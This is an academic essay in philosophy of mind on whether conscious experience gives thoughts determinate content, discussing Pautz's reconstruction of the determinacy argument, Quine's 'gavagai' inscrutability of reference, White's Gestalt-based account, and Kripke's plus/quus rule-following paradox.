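# Does Only Conscious Experience Give Thoughts Determinate Content?

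## The argument and its terms

Phenomenal intentionality is the aboutness a mental state has because of what it is like to be in that state. Several philosophers, among them Terence Horgan, George Graham, Galen Strawson and David Pitt, think that human thought depends on it, and one of their main reasons is that our thoughts seem to have definite content. A woman thinking about her front door takes herself to be thinking about the door, not its front surface or a brief stage in its history. Yet a complete record of her nerve cells, her behaviour and her dealings with doors seems to fit all three interpretations. If her thought is nevertheless about the door, something must make it so, and these philosophers think her conscious experience does.

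Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief about Paris, a fear of spiders, a sentence and a road map all have it, so the word has no special tie to intending. The content of a thought, experience or sentence is what it represents. Two people can have different attitudes to the same content, as when one wonders whether it will snow and the other is sure that it will. A thought's content is determinate when there is a fact about which of several rival things it represents.

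Phenomenal character is what it is like to be in a conscious state. Tasting coffee and stubbing a toe, for example, differ in phenomenal character. Sensory phenomenology, in the broad sense usual in this debate, includes perception, bodily feeling, emotion, mental imagery and inner speech, and few people doubt that it exists. Cognitive phenomenology, the supposed phenomenal character of thinking itself over and above the sensory kind, is more contentious. Horgan and Tienson (2002) illustrate it with the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which a listener may hear as a complaint about relatives who visit or about having to visit them. They find the two experiences quite different even though the sound is the same, and they attribute the difference to how the listener understands the sentence. They also describe someone in a workshop who, while talking philosophy, reaches for a tool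 that is out of sight in a cabinet. The thought that the tool is in that cabinet comes without words, but in their view there is still something it is like to have it.

Opponents examine apparently wordless thoughts and report only imagery, emotion and inner speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016, revised May 2026) describes the dispute as an apparent stalemate, since each side appeals to its own introspection.

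### Indeterminacy and its neighbours

Suppose a man doodles a face during a telephone call, with nobody in mind. The face looks like Anna, and so it also looks like her identical twin, Berta. No fact settles whether it is a picture of Anna or of Berta, so more research into the doodle would not answer the question. Indeterminacy is this lack of a fact that would settle the question.

Suppose instead that an unlabelled photograph of one twin turns up in a drawer. Perhaps nobody alive can tell which sister it shows, but one of the two stood in front of the camera. This is underdetermination, where there is an answer but the evidence doesn't settle it. W. V. O. Quine's thesis about meaning, from which the whole debate descends, concerns cases like the doodle. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stresses that his scepticism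 is not about our ability to find out what speakers mean, because on his view there is no determinate meaning to find. Hossein Khani points out in *Quine and First-Person Authority* that if speakers did have determinate meanings, a translator's troubles would shrink to a problem of evidence. The difference matters for the role of consciousness because an argument that established only underdetermination would give no reason to bring in experience, since some undiscovered physical fact might settle the content.

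A word is vague when it has borderline cases. "Bald" clearly applies to some people and clearly doesn't apply to others, but for a man with thinning hair there may be no right answer. Some philosophers count this as indeterminacy too, but it arises in borderline cases, whereas in Quine's best-known example, a rabbit and the undetached parts of a rabbit are both candidate contents even when the animal is in full view.

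Ambiguity is less troubling than indeterminacy. "Meet me at the bank" can refer to a financial bank or a riverbank, but each meaning is definite enough, and the writer of the note had one of them in mind. Clearing up an ambiguity ordinarily assumes that there is a fact about what the writer had in mind, which is exactly what Quine doubted.

### The argument in four steps

Graham, Horgan and Tienson argued from determinacy to consciousness briefly, in several places. In 2013 Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, set out their reasoning in numbered lines in order to criticise it. With one intermediate line folded in, it runs:

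1. There are determinate facts about what we think.
2. The physical facts do not fix them.
3. If the physical facts do not fix them, only cognitive phenomenology could.
4. So cognitive phenomenology fixes what we think.

In this argument, "fix" means "necessitate". The physical facts fix what a woman thinks if anyone who matched her in every physical respect, including surroundings and history, would have to think the same thing. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

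Denying premise 1 means agreeing with Quine that there is often no fact about what a person is thinking, even for the person herself. Pautz suggests a milder denial: someone might keep determinacy for beliefs close to perception, such as the belief that a tomato is on the table, but concede that beliefs about electrons or arithmetic are radically indeterminate. Horgan and Graham reply that determinacy in general is just obvious, though Pautz doubts that introspection can settle such a theoretical question.

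Someone who denies premise 2 holds that some physical fact selects one content. The candidates include the causes of a thought, the biological function of the brain state that carries it, the thinker's dispositions, and how natural one content is compared with its rivals ("green" marks a real similarity among things, unlike "green until Tuesday and blue afterwards"). Quine's rabbit example and disputes over what a frog's brain represents when the frog snaps at a fly both test this premise. Pautz complains that Graham, Horgan and Tienson neither give a reason in principle why every physical account must fail nor work through the accounts one by one.

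Defenders of the premise sometimes appeal to a Martian who knows every physical fact about the Earth but cannot tell whether we are thinking of rabbits or of rabbit parts. The Martian's ignorance does not show that the physical facts leave the matter open, since most physicalists accept that physical facts may necessitate a mental fact that nobody could deduce from them. Physicalists face a harder demand, which Pautz himself presses, to explain how dispositions and causes single out one content from its many rivals.

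Premises 1 and 2 together also imply that physicalism is false, since there would be facts about what we think that the physical facts as a whole do not fix. Graham, Horgan and Tienson themselves allowed that their position might amount to dualism. A defender could try to avoid this by reading "physical" narrowly in premise 2, so that experience counts as a further physical fact that the premise does not cover. Pautz replies that if the experience of thinking is a functional property, a matter of causes and effects, then functional facts fix content after all, and the theory inherits every difficulty that the older functional theories faced. If the experience is instead an intrinsic state of the brain, then one pattern of neural activity would necessitate the thought that two plus two equals four, even in a brain where that pattern had no connection with counting, imagery or anything else.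 Pautz calls this absurd, though someone who already believes that thought depends only on what goes on inside the head may find it less so.

Premise 3 is the least defended of the three. It excludes every source of determinacy except physical facts and cognitive phenomenology, and Pautz names two others. On his own view, sensory experience has its own content, which physical facts do not explain, and that content, together with the functional facts, gives our thoughts all the determinacy they have. To refute him, his opponents would have to describe a community exactly like ours in physical make-up and sensory experience, but without cognitive phenomenology, and show that its members' thoughts were far less determinate than ours. He finds that they have not shown this. The other option is primitivism, the view that intentionality is a basic feature of minds that nothing else explains. Franz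 Brentano held such a view in the nineteenth century, and Paul Boghossian observed in 1989 that it can be used to answer the sceptic about meaning without appealing to a feeling of thinking.

Some objections contradict the argument's conclusion directly, without showing which premise is false. Perhaps cognitive phenomenology is too coarse to distinguish a thought about a thousand-sided figure from a thought about a million-sided one, or perhaps a momentary experience cannot settle how a rule applies to infinitely many numbers. A philosopher who accepts such an objection and still believes premises 2 and 3 has to give up premise 1, which turns an argument meant to rescue determinate thought into an argument against it.

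### Existence and determination

The conclusion goes well beyond the claim that thinking has a phenomenal character of its own, or "cognitive phenomenology". Pautz calls that claim the existence thesis. He separates it from the phenomenal determination thesis, which is that having a certain cognitive phenomenology necessitates thinking a certain content. Pautz states this more exactly: at least some of the phenomenal properties of thinking are each tied to a single content, so that nobody could have the property without also having an occurrent belief or desire with that content. An occurrent belief is one passing through the mind now, unlike the belief that grass is green, which most people keep even in their sleep.

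One can accept the existence thesis without accepting that cognitive phenomenology determines content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a case in which every thought comes with one of two feelings, a general sense of understanding or a general sense of confusion. These feelings would belong only to thinking, but they would not distinguish a thought about rabbits from a thought about income tax. So the examples that favour cognitive phenomenology, including the one about boring relatives, do not by themselves show that it determines content. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that determination would require phenomenal and intentional states to vary together in a particular way, and that the examples do not establish any such pattern.

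The determination thesis is that experience determines content, and it doesn't require the reverse. Robert Wilson reported an experiment on himself in which he thought twice that George Bush was President. The first time he experienced sounds and pictures from a televised speech, and the second time he noticed nothing distinctive. If he was right, the same content can go with different experiences. That would count against Horgan and Tienson's view that each content has its own phenomenal character, but it is compatible with the determination thesis. A counterexample to that thesis would need the same cognitive phenomenology with two different contents.

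Defenders usually limit the thesis to narrow content, the content that any two internally alike subjects share, whatever their surroundings. Horgan and Tienson's example is a person's belief that a picture is hanging crooked on the wall behind them. They hold that anyone who has the experience of believing this thereby believes it, even a brain in a vat that has never been near a wall.

It remains unclear how experience gives thoughts determinate content. Strawson raises the question himself and answers, "It just can." Horgan and Graham (2010) left a detailed account for future work, and White, in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, calls claims that phenomenal theories solve the problem "largely programmatic". In *The Quality of Thought*, Pitt (2024) treats the link between the experience of thinking a concept and the property the concept describes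 as primitive. Every theory has to leave something unexplained, but a physicalist who simply asserted that brain states have determinate contents would persuade nobody, so phenomenal theories need a better justification than that. Pitt proposes that we know from the inside which content we are thinking, whereas nobody has that kind of access to the causal relations on which rival theories rely.

### Weak, moderate and strong versions

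The phenomenal intentionality theory is a general theory of intentionality, or aboutness. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguishes three versions by strength. On the weak version, some intentional states are phenomenal intentional states, meaning that phenomenal consciousness constitutes their intentionality. On the moderate version, every intentional state either is a phenomenal intentional state or has its intentionality at least partly in virtue of such states. On the strong version, all intentional states are phenomenal intentional states. All three versions concern only the intentional states that actually exist and leave open what other kinds of minds are possible.

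Many philosophers accept the weak version, because it follows from the popular view that conscious experiences are a kind of representation. Most people who call themselves phenomenal intentionality theorists hold the moderate version, and they must explain how a sleeper's belief that grass is green has its content. John Searle treats such a belief as a disposition to have conscious states. Horgan and Tienson appeal to its functional connections with conscious states, and Uriah Kriegel appeals to how an ideal interpreter would interpret it. Katalin Farkas, Angela Mendelovici and Pitt have defended the strong version, which denies that unconscious states can derive content from conscious ones. Pitt suggests that we may not need unconscious thoughts, and that unconscious brain states are no more thoughts than the states of a hard drive are photographs.

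If the four-step argument is sound, the weak version of the general theory follows, but the moderate version also requires the further account of unconscious belief. The moderate version could be true even if the argument fails, since Pautz and Brian Loar in effect confine phenomenal intentionality to sensory states and hold that thoughts draw their content from those states.

### From Quine to Pitt

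Quine set the problem in *Word and Object* (1960), where he argued that rival translations of a speaker's words can fit all her dispositions to behave, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), raised a similar doubt about whether anyone means plus rather than "quus", a function that agrees with plus in every sum the person has so far worked out. He considered whether a special experience of meaning plus could settle the matter, and thought it could not. Searle replied to Quine in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987). He argued that each of us knows the difference between meaning a rabbit and meaning a stage of a rabbit, so Quine's behaviourism, which implies there is no difference, must be false. Horgan and Tienson developed this first-person reply in 2002, arguing that the two thoughts differ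 in phenomenal character, or what it is like to have them. Pitt added an argument from self-knowledge in 2004. Graham, Horgan and Tienson then stated the determinacy argument in *Consciousness and intentionality* (2007), and Strawson in 2008 applied the same idea to the question of which link in a long causal chain a thought is about. In 2012 Horgan and Graham extended it to the question of why a concept of horses is still a concept of horses alone when zebras in the mist sometimes trigger it. Pitt's 2024 book goes further than most of this earlier work by identifying the content of a thought with a kind of experience and dispensing with wide content.

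## A rabbit or its undetached parts: Quine's case against determinate reference

Quine imagined a linguist who has to learn a language with no interpreter, dictionary or related language to help her. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and she writes down "rabbit" as a first guess, which she has to test by asking questions. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, she has already worked out that "evet" means yes and "york" means no. She points to a rabbit of a different colour, asks "Gavagai?" and hears "evet". She points to an owl, asks again and hears "york". So the word doesn't seem to stand for a colour or for animals in general.

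Quine allows his imagined linguist far more evidence than any real one could collect. She can use every answer the speaker would give under any stimulation of his senses, including stimulations that never occur. The stimulations that would prompt a yes to "Gavagai?", together with those that would prompt a no, make up what Quine calls the stimulus meaning of the sentence. Suppose it closely, though not perfectly, matches the stimulus meaning of the one-word English sentence "Rabbit". Quine's example of a mismatch involves a local fly that keeps company with rabbits. A native who spots the fly beside a half-seen animal says yes where the linguist would hesitate. Quine still thinks a close match is enough to let her translate the whole sentence as "There's a rabbit".

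The noun inside the sentence is harder to translate. An undetached rabbit part is any portion of a rabbit still attached to the rest, such as an ear or a foot. A rabbit stage is a brief slice of a rabbit's life, such as a tenth of a second. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, and the same light reaches the eye from all of them. Any stimulation that would prompt a yes if "gavagai" applied to rabbits would therefore also do so if it applied to parts or stages. Quine adds two stranger candidates. One is the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, and the other is rabbithood, a universal present wherever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't distinguish these candidates, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to one of its parts, its current stage and a portion of the scattered object.

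### Two manuals for one language

Counting seems a more promising test because a rabbit has many parts, so the linguist could ask the speaker whether there is one gavagai here or several. But to ask him, she also has to translate his words for "one" and "same". Suppose "bik" seems to mean "is the same as" and "tam" seems to mean "there is exactly one". She might write either of the following translation manuals.

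| Native word | First manual | Second manual |
|---|---|---|
| gavagai | rabbit | undetached rabbit part |
| bik | is the same as | is part of the same animal as |
| tam | there is exactly one | there is at least one, and all of them are parts of a single animal |
| sul | is asleep | belongs to an animal that is asleep |

The linguist points to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks whether this gavagai bik that gavagai. The speaker says yes, which is correct on both manuals. On the first, he has agreed that this rabbit is the same as that rabbit, and on the second, that this rabbit part and that one are parts of the same animal. When she points to the ears of two different rabbits, he says no, which is also correct on both. He assents to "Tam gavagai" when one rabbit is in view and dissents when there are two. The second manual needs its new translation of "tam" here. If she had changed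 only the noun, he would be wrongly saying that there is exactly one rabbit part, when one rabbit has many.

The second manual keeps passing because it follows a simple rule. When the first manual translates the speaker as saying something about a rabbit, the second translates him as saying it about the animal that a rabbit part belongs to. Every rabbit has undetached parts, and (leaving aside pregnant rabbits) every undetached rabbit part belongs to exactly one rabbit. So some rabbit is asleep if and only if some undetached rabbit part belongs to a sleeping animal. The two translations are also equivalent for sentences with "bik", and adding "not", "and" or "some" keeps them equivalent. They are therefore true in exactly the same circumstances for any sentence in this small vocabulary, and nothing the speaker says or would say can be evidence for one manual over the other. A manual for rabbit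 stages, which is the version Quine himself spells out, works the same way, with "bik" translated as "is a stage of the same animal as".

Quine did not write a rival translation manual for a whole language, which he admitted would mean doing all the work of translation a second time. He thought it enough to consider how few sentences the linguist can translate by independent evidence and how little those sentences constrain the translation of the rest. So the equivalence can be proved for the toy language, but it is a conjecture for a language with words for ears and houses.

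### Why Quine thought there was no fact to find

The linguist's translation of the whole sentence "Gavagai" is a hypothesis that could be wrong, because the speaker's dispositions either match an English speaker's or they don't, whatever she guesses. But Quine thought her translation of the noun could be neither right nor wrong, because no fact makes "gavagai" refer to rabbits and not to their parts or stages. This conclusion is known as the inscrutability of reference.

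To establish this, Quine needs his physicalism as well as two manuals that fit equally well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up his physicalism as the view that either the physical facts fix what a word refers to or there is no fact about it. For language, he took the relevant physical facts to be dispositions to speak. Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the difference between the two cases. Choosing a theory of nature settles whether there are trees, for those who accept it, but leaves open how to translate "gavagai". Two translators who accept the same complete theory agree about every physical fact, including what the native would say in any situation, but they can still translate his words differently without contradicting the theory.

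The reply works only if dispositions to speak are the only things in the complete theory of nature that bear on meaning. Quine granted that a bilingual who feels that her translations are uniquely right may have some neural state that matches up the sentences of her two languages. But a second bilingual, he said, could match them differently and still speak each language exactly as the first one does. This is a good reason not to treat a bilingual's habits as the standard of correct translation, but it doesn't show that neural facts are irrelevant to what a person with only one language means. A physicalist who isn't a behaviourist can therefore still look for facts about the brain that help determine meaning.

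White argues that physicalists can't fix reference by appealing to causes either, and his argument applies to thoughts as well as words. Rabbits, rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts necessarily occur together and affect the senses in the same way, so a theory on which a thought is about whatever causes it can't determine which of them the thought is about. The problem also arises within English, since anyone can apply the second manual to another English speaker's word "rabbit" or to their own. Searle refused to accept this consequence.

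### What it is like to think "Lo, a rabbit"

In *Consciousness and intentionality*, Graham, Horgan and Tienson answer Quine with his own example. They write that what it is like to think "Lo, a rabbit" is different from what it is like to think "Lo, a collection of undetached rabbit parts".

"Phenomenal Intentionality and Content Determinacy" (Horgan and Graham 2012) gives more general examples, in a passage that *Finding the Feel* (Bayne and McClelland 2016) quotes as representative of the view. Hoping that Hillary Clinton will be elected president is unlike wondering whether she will be, though the content is the same. Thinking that she will be elected is also unlike thinking that she won't be, though both are cases of thinking. The rabbit case needs the second kind of difference, where the attitude stays the same and only the content changes.

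These philosophers argue that something besides the physical facts must fix content, but their claim that experience can do it is closer to an assertion, and Pautz complains that they offer little more than that. The rabbit example doesn't isolate a difference in cognitive phenomenology either. "Lo, a collection of undetached rabbit parts" is much longer than "Lo, a rabbit" and sounds different in inner speech, and it may bring to mind a butcher's diagram. Those are sensory differences, which opponents of cognitive phenomenology accept. In the example of the boring relatives, the words stayed the same and only the listener's understanding changed. A comparable rabbit example would have someone silently say "rabbit" twice with the same imagery, meaning whole animals the first time and undetached parts the second. It is hard to be confident what they would notice by introspection.

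Suppose there is a difference even then. It would show that the woman had two different thoughts, but we would still need to know why one is about whole rabbits and the other about parts. Pautz presses this question by imagining the two experiences swapped. Defenders answer that the experience of thinking about a rabbit already presents a rabbit as a rabbit, so it doesn't need interpreting. That would answer the question, but it is just the determination thesis applied to rabbits. In support, Horgan and Graham argue that the same experience would explain how we know what we are thinking. A thought like "Lo, a rabbit", prompted by an animal in plain view, should be among the easiest cases for them, but Bailey and Richards hold that we lack adequate reason to think phenomenology determines even perceptual beliefs.

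Bayne and McClelland raise a difficulty for the idea that content shows up in experience at all. Seeing a blue wall ten metres away and merely judging that it is there seem to have the same content. If content makes its own contribution to experience, the two states should share some felt element, even though seeing and judging are different attitudes, but Bayne and McClelland can find none. The same comparison applies to seeing a rabbit and thinking, with one's eyes shut, that a rabbit is there. The determination thesis could survive this objection, because it allows different experiences to have the same content. But the objection weakens the Clinton examples, which are supposed to show that a thought's content makes its own discernible contribution to what the thought is like.

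"Rabbit" is also a natural-kind word, so its reference may depend partly on the speaker's surroundings, and experience presumably cannot fix those. Defenders can accept this, because a narrow content that distinguished whole animals from their parts would be enough to answer Quine.

### White rabbits and rabbit ears

If ordinary facts about speech already exclude the strange manuals, there is no need to call on experience. Gareth Evans argued in "Identity and Predication" (1975) that Quine's alternatives break down when speakers combine nouns with other words. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, sets out one of his objections as a trilemma about the word "white". Picture a brown rabbit with one white foot. The speaker will not call it a white rabbit. A translator who thinks that his word for "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts must say what his word for "white" applies to, and there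 seem to be three options:

- If "white" applies to white things, then the foot is both white and a rabbit part, so the speaker should say that there is a white rabbit here.
- If "white" applies to the parts of white rabbits, the brown rabbit causes no trouble, but "white house" comes out wrong.
- If "white" applies to the parts of any white thing, white houses are fine, but the foot is a white thing, so its parts count as white and the brown rabbit causes trouble again.

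The toy language avoided the trilemma because it had no nouns for anything except rabbits. To deal with a richer language, Williams lets the noun affect what the adjective applies to. When we talk about rabbits, he groups all the parts of a single rabbit, and when we talk about feet, all the parts of a single foot. "White" then applies to a part if its whole group has a white outer surface. So if only a rabbit's foot is white, the parts of that foot count as white in "white foot" but not in "white rabbit."

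Some philosophers use a device like this for reasons unrelated to Quine, although it looks contrived. A sculptor made a statue 35 years ago from clay that is millions of years old. If the statue and the clay are now the same object, how old is it? One answer is that the noun determines which earlier things we count as part of the object's history, so "the statue is 35 years old" and "the clay is millions of years old" can both be true.

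In 1993, Jerry Fodor raised an objection using nouns for an animal and a part of that animal, such as "rabbit" and "ear". Any piece of a rabbit's ear is an undetached part of both a rabbit and an ear. So if the speaker's nouns apply to undetached parts, "A is an ear and A is a rabbit" is true of that piece, but no speaker would agree to it. The objection is harder to evade because that sentence is a plain conjunction, and Quine himself held that patterns of assent and dissent are enough to identify a language's word for "and". The translator therefore can't reinterpret that word to save the manual.

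Williams tries letting the context affect the nouns too. When the talk is of ears, he groups only the parts of the ear, and since they don't make up a rabbit, nothing there counts as a rabbit. But the context might change mid-sentence. "Ear" could set one grouping and "rabbit" another, as happened with the clay and the statue, and then Fodor's absurd sentence would be true after all. Williams concludes that this is a serious problem for the interpretation in terms of parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more optimistic view from Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard, who think a translator can always make further adjustments, even if the results are odd, since the natives may believe odd things.

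Rabbit stages are harder to rule out than undetached parts. Evans objected that a translator who chose stages could not handle tense, since a momentary stage can't have been running yesterday. Crispin Wright and Richard rejected his arguments, and Williams gives a systematic treatment on which "this rabbit was running" is true if an earlier stage of the same animal was running. The translator can also handle counting. A rabbit that spends Tuesday in a hutch has infinitely many momentary stages, but the translator can count all the stages of one animal as one, as the second manual does with parts. Fodor's example against parts doesn't obviously work against stages, because a momentary stage of a whole rabbit is not a momentary stage of an ear. Even if Fodor has ruled out parts, Quine needs only one surviving rival. If stages fit everything a speaker would say, then dispositions to speak don't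 determine what "rabbit" refers to.

Evans objected more generally that an account of a language must do more than fit what speakers say. He thought it should also be simple and should apply a noun to things whose boundaries its users are sensitive to. People notice where one rabbit ends and another begins, and they follow a rabbit as it runs behind a bush, but nobody in the story notices where one rabbit stage gives way to the next. Quine knew that translators prefer to pair short nouns with conspicuous whole objects, but he considered this a sensible working rule and denied that it was a law about how people speak.

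The disagreement is about whether simplicity and sensitivity to boundaries are only guides to what a word means, or also help give it that meaning. On the second view, facts about how people track rabbits could make "gavagai" refer to rabbits. Those facts are physical, or at least nobody has shown that they involve experience, so premise 2 of the determinacy argument would fail for its most famous example. Quine's case is strong against anyone who looks only at assent and dissent, but much weaker against Evans, because it doesn't explain why the physical basis of meaning should be so narrow.

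### Attention and Gestalt grouping

White finds a similar sensitivity to boundaries in perception, but he thinks it fixes content through experience. He does not use cognitive phenomenology, which he regards as dubious.

His account begins with Gestalt principles, the regularities by which vision organises a scene into objects. We tend to group things that are close together, look alike, lie within a closed outline or move together, and to see a connected region of uniform colour as a single thing. These principles favour the whole rabbit, because it has a continuous outline and fur of much the same texture all over, and its front and back halves move together. White thinks this common motion also leads us to group successive views of the rabbit as views of one lasting object, which would count against rabbit stages.

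Grouping marks off a region, and attention then selects one of the things in it. White compares this to the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people see as a duck or a rabbit depending on how they attend to it. He suggests that different ways of attending to a real rabbit could likewise make us see a rabbit, a rabbit stage or a collection of rabbit parts, and that the Gestalt principles explain why we nearly always see the rabbit. Even someone who stares at the rabbit's nose sees it as the nose of a larger, enduring animal, because vision keeps grouping things outside the focus of attention.

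White cites experiments to support the account. People shown several objects at once sometimes combine their features wrongly, for example by seeing the colour of one letter on another. William Prinzmetal found that they make this mistake less often between perceptual groups than within them, as one would expect if vision forms objects by grouping.

The effect of attention is more disputed. Marisa Carrasco and colleagues drew people's attention to one of two striped patches and found that they tended to say it had the higher contrast. Jacob Beck and Keith Schneider point out that the effect disappears when people only have to say whether the two patches look the same. They conclude that attention makes a thing stand out without changing how its properties appear. White doesn't need to settle this dispute, because he thinks standing out is enough to make something the object of the perception.

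The experiments are good evidence that vision treats a rabbit as a unit, but they don't show whether the experience itself contributes anything. Grouping and attention are also brain processes, and they might fix the content of perception while the experience is a mere by-product. White replies that without experience we would have little reason to think that grouping affects content at all. His example is the Kanizsa figure, three black discs with wedges cut out, arranged so that a bright white triangle seems to lie on top. Our main reason for thinking that we perceptually represent a triangle is that we seem to see one. But experience could be our main evidence for the content of perception without fixing that content, just as a rash can be the main evidence of measles without causing the disease.

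White's other, deeper reply is that unconscious states of the visual system can't give conscious perceptions determinate content unless they have it themselves, and causal theories leave open whether such a state represents a line, a stage of a line or a collection of line parts. He proposes that unconscious states derive their content from the experiences they normally help to produce. People with blindsight, for instance, say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can reliably guess whether a line shown there is horizontal. On White's view, a state in such a patient represents a horizontal line because the same state helps to produce a conscious perception of one in people with normal sight. This is consistent, but it relies on premise 2, that every physical account fails, and White argues only against theories that appeal to causes and biological functions. Someone who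 agreed with Evans could say that the grouping fixes the content whether or not anyone experiences it.

A follower of Quine would apply the two translation manuals to the psychology itself. When psychologists say that we see the ear and the foot as belonging to one thing, "one" has a different meaning under the second manual. White, following Searle, answers that Quine reaches this result only by ignoring first-person evidence. Whether that answer succeeds depends on whether experience has determinate content before anyone describes it, which White believes and Quine would deny.

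If White is right, premise 3 fails, much as Pautz suggested. White would still have to explain how someone can think about a rabbit when none is in sight. Following Christopher Peacocke, he tentatively suggests that to have certain concepts, a person must be disposed to use them when in certain perceptual states. Thoughts would then get their determinacy partly from dispositions after all, but these would be dispositions to respond to experiences that already have definite content.

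## Plus or quus: can an experience fix infinitely many cases?

White's account of the rabbit starts from perception, which makes it hard to extend to arithmetic. Nobody sees the addition function, and it has no outline for vision to group or attention to select. Yet the thought that two plus two equals four seems as definite as any other. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, Kripke argued that it is hard to find any fact that makes it definite.

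Suppose a woman has done thousands of sums, all with numbers below 57. (Everyone's sums stop somewhere, and a low limit keeps the example simple.) She now adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. He agrees that 125 is the sum of the two numbers, but he suggests that in her earlier calculations "+" never stood for addition. It stood for a function that Kripke names "quus":

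- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5 otherwise

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

The functions agree in the first two rows, which are like the sums she has already done. So her past answers fit the hypothesis that she meant quus just as well as the hypothesis that she meant plus.

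Kripke grants that the sceptic's suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about the woman must make it false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two demands on that fact. It must determine that she meant plus, and it must explain why she ought to answer 125 now. The sceptic lets her assume that her memory is perfect and her arithmetic flawless, because he is asking whether there was any fact about what she meant, not how she knows it. He starts with her past only because he needs meaningful words to state his case, but if nothing settled what she meant last year, then nothing settles what she means today either.

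Unlike Quine, Kripke puts no behaviourist limits on the facts she may cite, so she can appeal to her brain, her mental images and her feelings as well as her speech. *The meaning paradox* (2020), a course handout on Kripke, points out that this makes his argument harder to dismiss than Quine's. Searle could object that Quine excluded the first-person point of view from the start, but Kripke includes it and still finds nothing in it that favours plus.

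The argument also applies to thoughts that nobody puts into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* gives the example of a desire to smoke a Bolivar Number 3 cigar. Smoking a Bolivar satisfies the desire and smoking a Café Crème doesn't, much as 125 accords with the rule for addition and 5 doesn't. If no fact determines which answers accord with a rule, there may also be no fact about what would satisfy a desire or make a belief true.

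### Past use, instructions and dispositions

The woman's past calculations can't settle the matter, since they gave her "only a finite number of examples" (Kripke's phrase, quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*). But she may protest that she also learned a method for adding. To add two numbers, she counts out a heap of marbles for each, pushes the heaps together and counts the result. With heaps of 68 and 57, the method gives 125.

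The sceptic now suggests that by "count" she may have meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it, unless it was formed by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. If she insists that she meant the result to be independent of how the heap was formed, he asks whether by "independent" she meant independent, or something that agrees with it only for small heaps. Each instruction she cites contains words she has applied to only finitely many cases, so each needs a further instruction to interpret it.

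A general law of addition can stop this regress only if it applies to every number. The law is that adding the next number after y to x gives the next number after x + y, whatever x and y are. Quus breaks it, because 10 quus 56 is 66 but 10 quus 57 is 5 instead of 67. Addition is the only function on the whole numbers that satisfies both this law and the rule that adding zero changes nothing. But the woman has applied the phrase "whatever x and y are" to only finitely many numbers too, so Kripke's sceptic can suppose that it covered only those below 57.

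A more promising answer appeals to her dispositions. A glass that never breaks may still be fragile, because it would break if someone dropped it. In the same way, the woman may have been disposed to answer 125 to "68 + 57" long before anyone asked. That disposition would have distinguished plus from quus, at least as Kripke first defines quus. Kripke makes three objections to the view that she means whatever function her dispositions follow.

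One problem is that if a person's answers determine which function he means, none of them can count as mistakes. Suppose a man answers 10 to "6 + 5", 11 to "6 + 6" and 12 to "6 + 7". If his answers determine which function he means, he means a function other than plus and calculates it perfectly. To say instead, as we would like to, that he means plus and keeps making the same mistake, we need some other fact about what he means, which is the fact we were looking for.

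Kripke also objects that dispositions concern what someone will say, whereas meaning concerns what she ought to say. If the woman meant plus, then 125 is correct even when she is drunk and would answer 5. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke regarded this as the chief objection and thought that nearly all the others reduced to it. His remaining objection, that our dispositions are finite, is a bigger problem for the physicalist because it applies even to someone who never makes a mistake.

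### Functions that differ only where nobody can check

At one digit a second, reading out a number with ten billion digits would take more than three hundred years. Let quus₁ be a function that gives 5 if either number has more than ten billion digits and otherwise agrees with plus. Let quus₂ do the same with a limit of eleven billion digits, quus₃ with twelve billion, and so on without end. These functions are all different, but no one will ever work through a sum on which any of them differs from plus. No one is disposed to either, because anyone who tried would die before finishing.

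The definition needs a small repair because some enormous numbers have short names. Anyone can see, for example, that doubling 1 followed by twenty billion zeros gives 2 followed by twenty billion zeros. The sceptic can avoid such cases by letting his functions differ from plus only for numbers with no short name. There are plenty of these, because there are far more numbers of that length than short descriptions.

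Pautz uses a series of this kind and considers it the heart of Kripke's problem. When the woman does her simplest sum, she might believe any of infinitely many things: that two plus two equals four, that two quus₁ two equals four, that two quus₂ two equals four, and so on. All of them are true, so the principle that people mostly believe truths doesn't favour any of them. Every truth of arithmetic is true in all possible circumstances. So if someone counted these candidates as one belief because they are true in the same possible circumstances, they would also have to count the belief that two plus two equals four as the same as the belief that five plus seven equals twelve, which few philosophers accept.

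Perhaps her dispositions include what she would do if she had more time and a larger brain. A defender of this view can point out that science often idealises, as when a physicist treats gas molecules as if they took up no room. Kripke replies that we have no idea what would happen to a person if her brain were packed with extra matter. She might go mad, or begin to calculate something like quus. We could rule out those outcomes by stipulating that she keeps her intention to add and gains the means to carry it out. But that assumes her intention is about plus, and the sceptic asked what makes it about plus and not quus₁.

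The comparison with physics is better than Kripke allows, since we can often tell what a system would do without some interfering factor even if we could never remove it. But it is hard to say what counts as interference here. If the woman means plus, her limited memory keeps her from calculating large sums, but if she means quus₁, it keeps her from answering 5 where she should. There are many ways to enlarge her brain, and we seem to choose among them by already knowing which function it is supposed to calculate.

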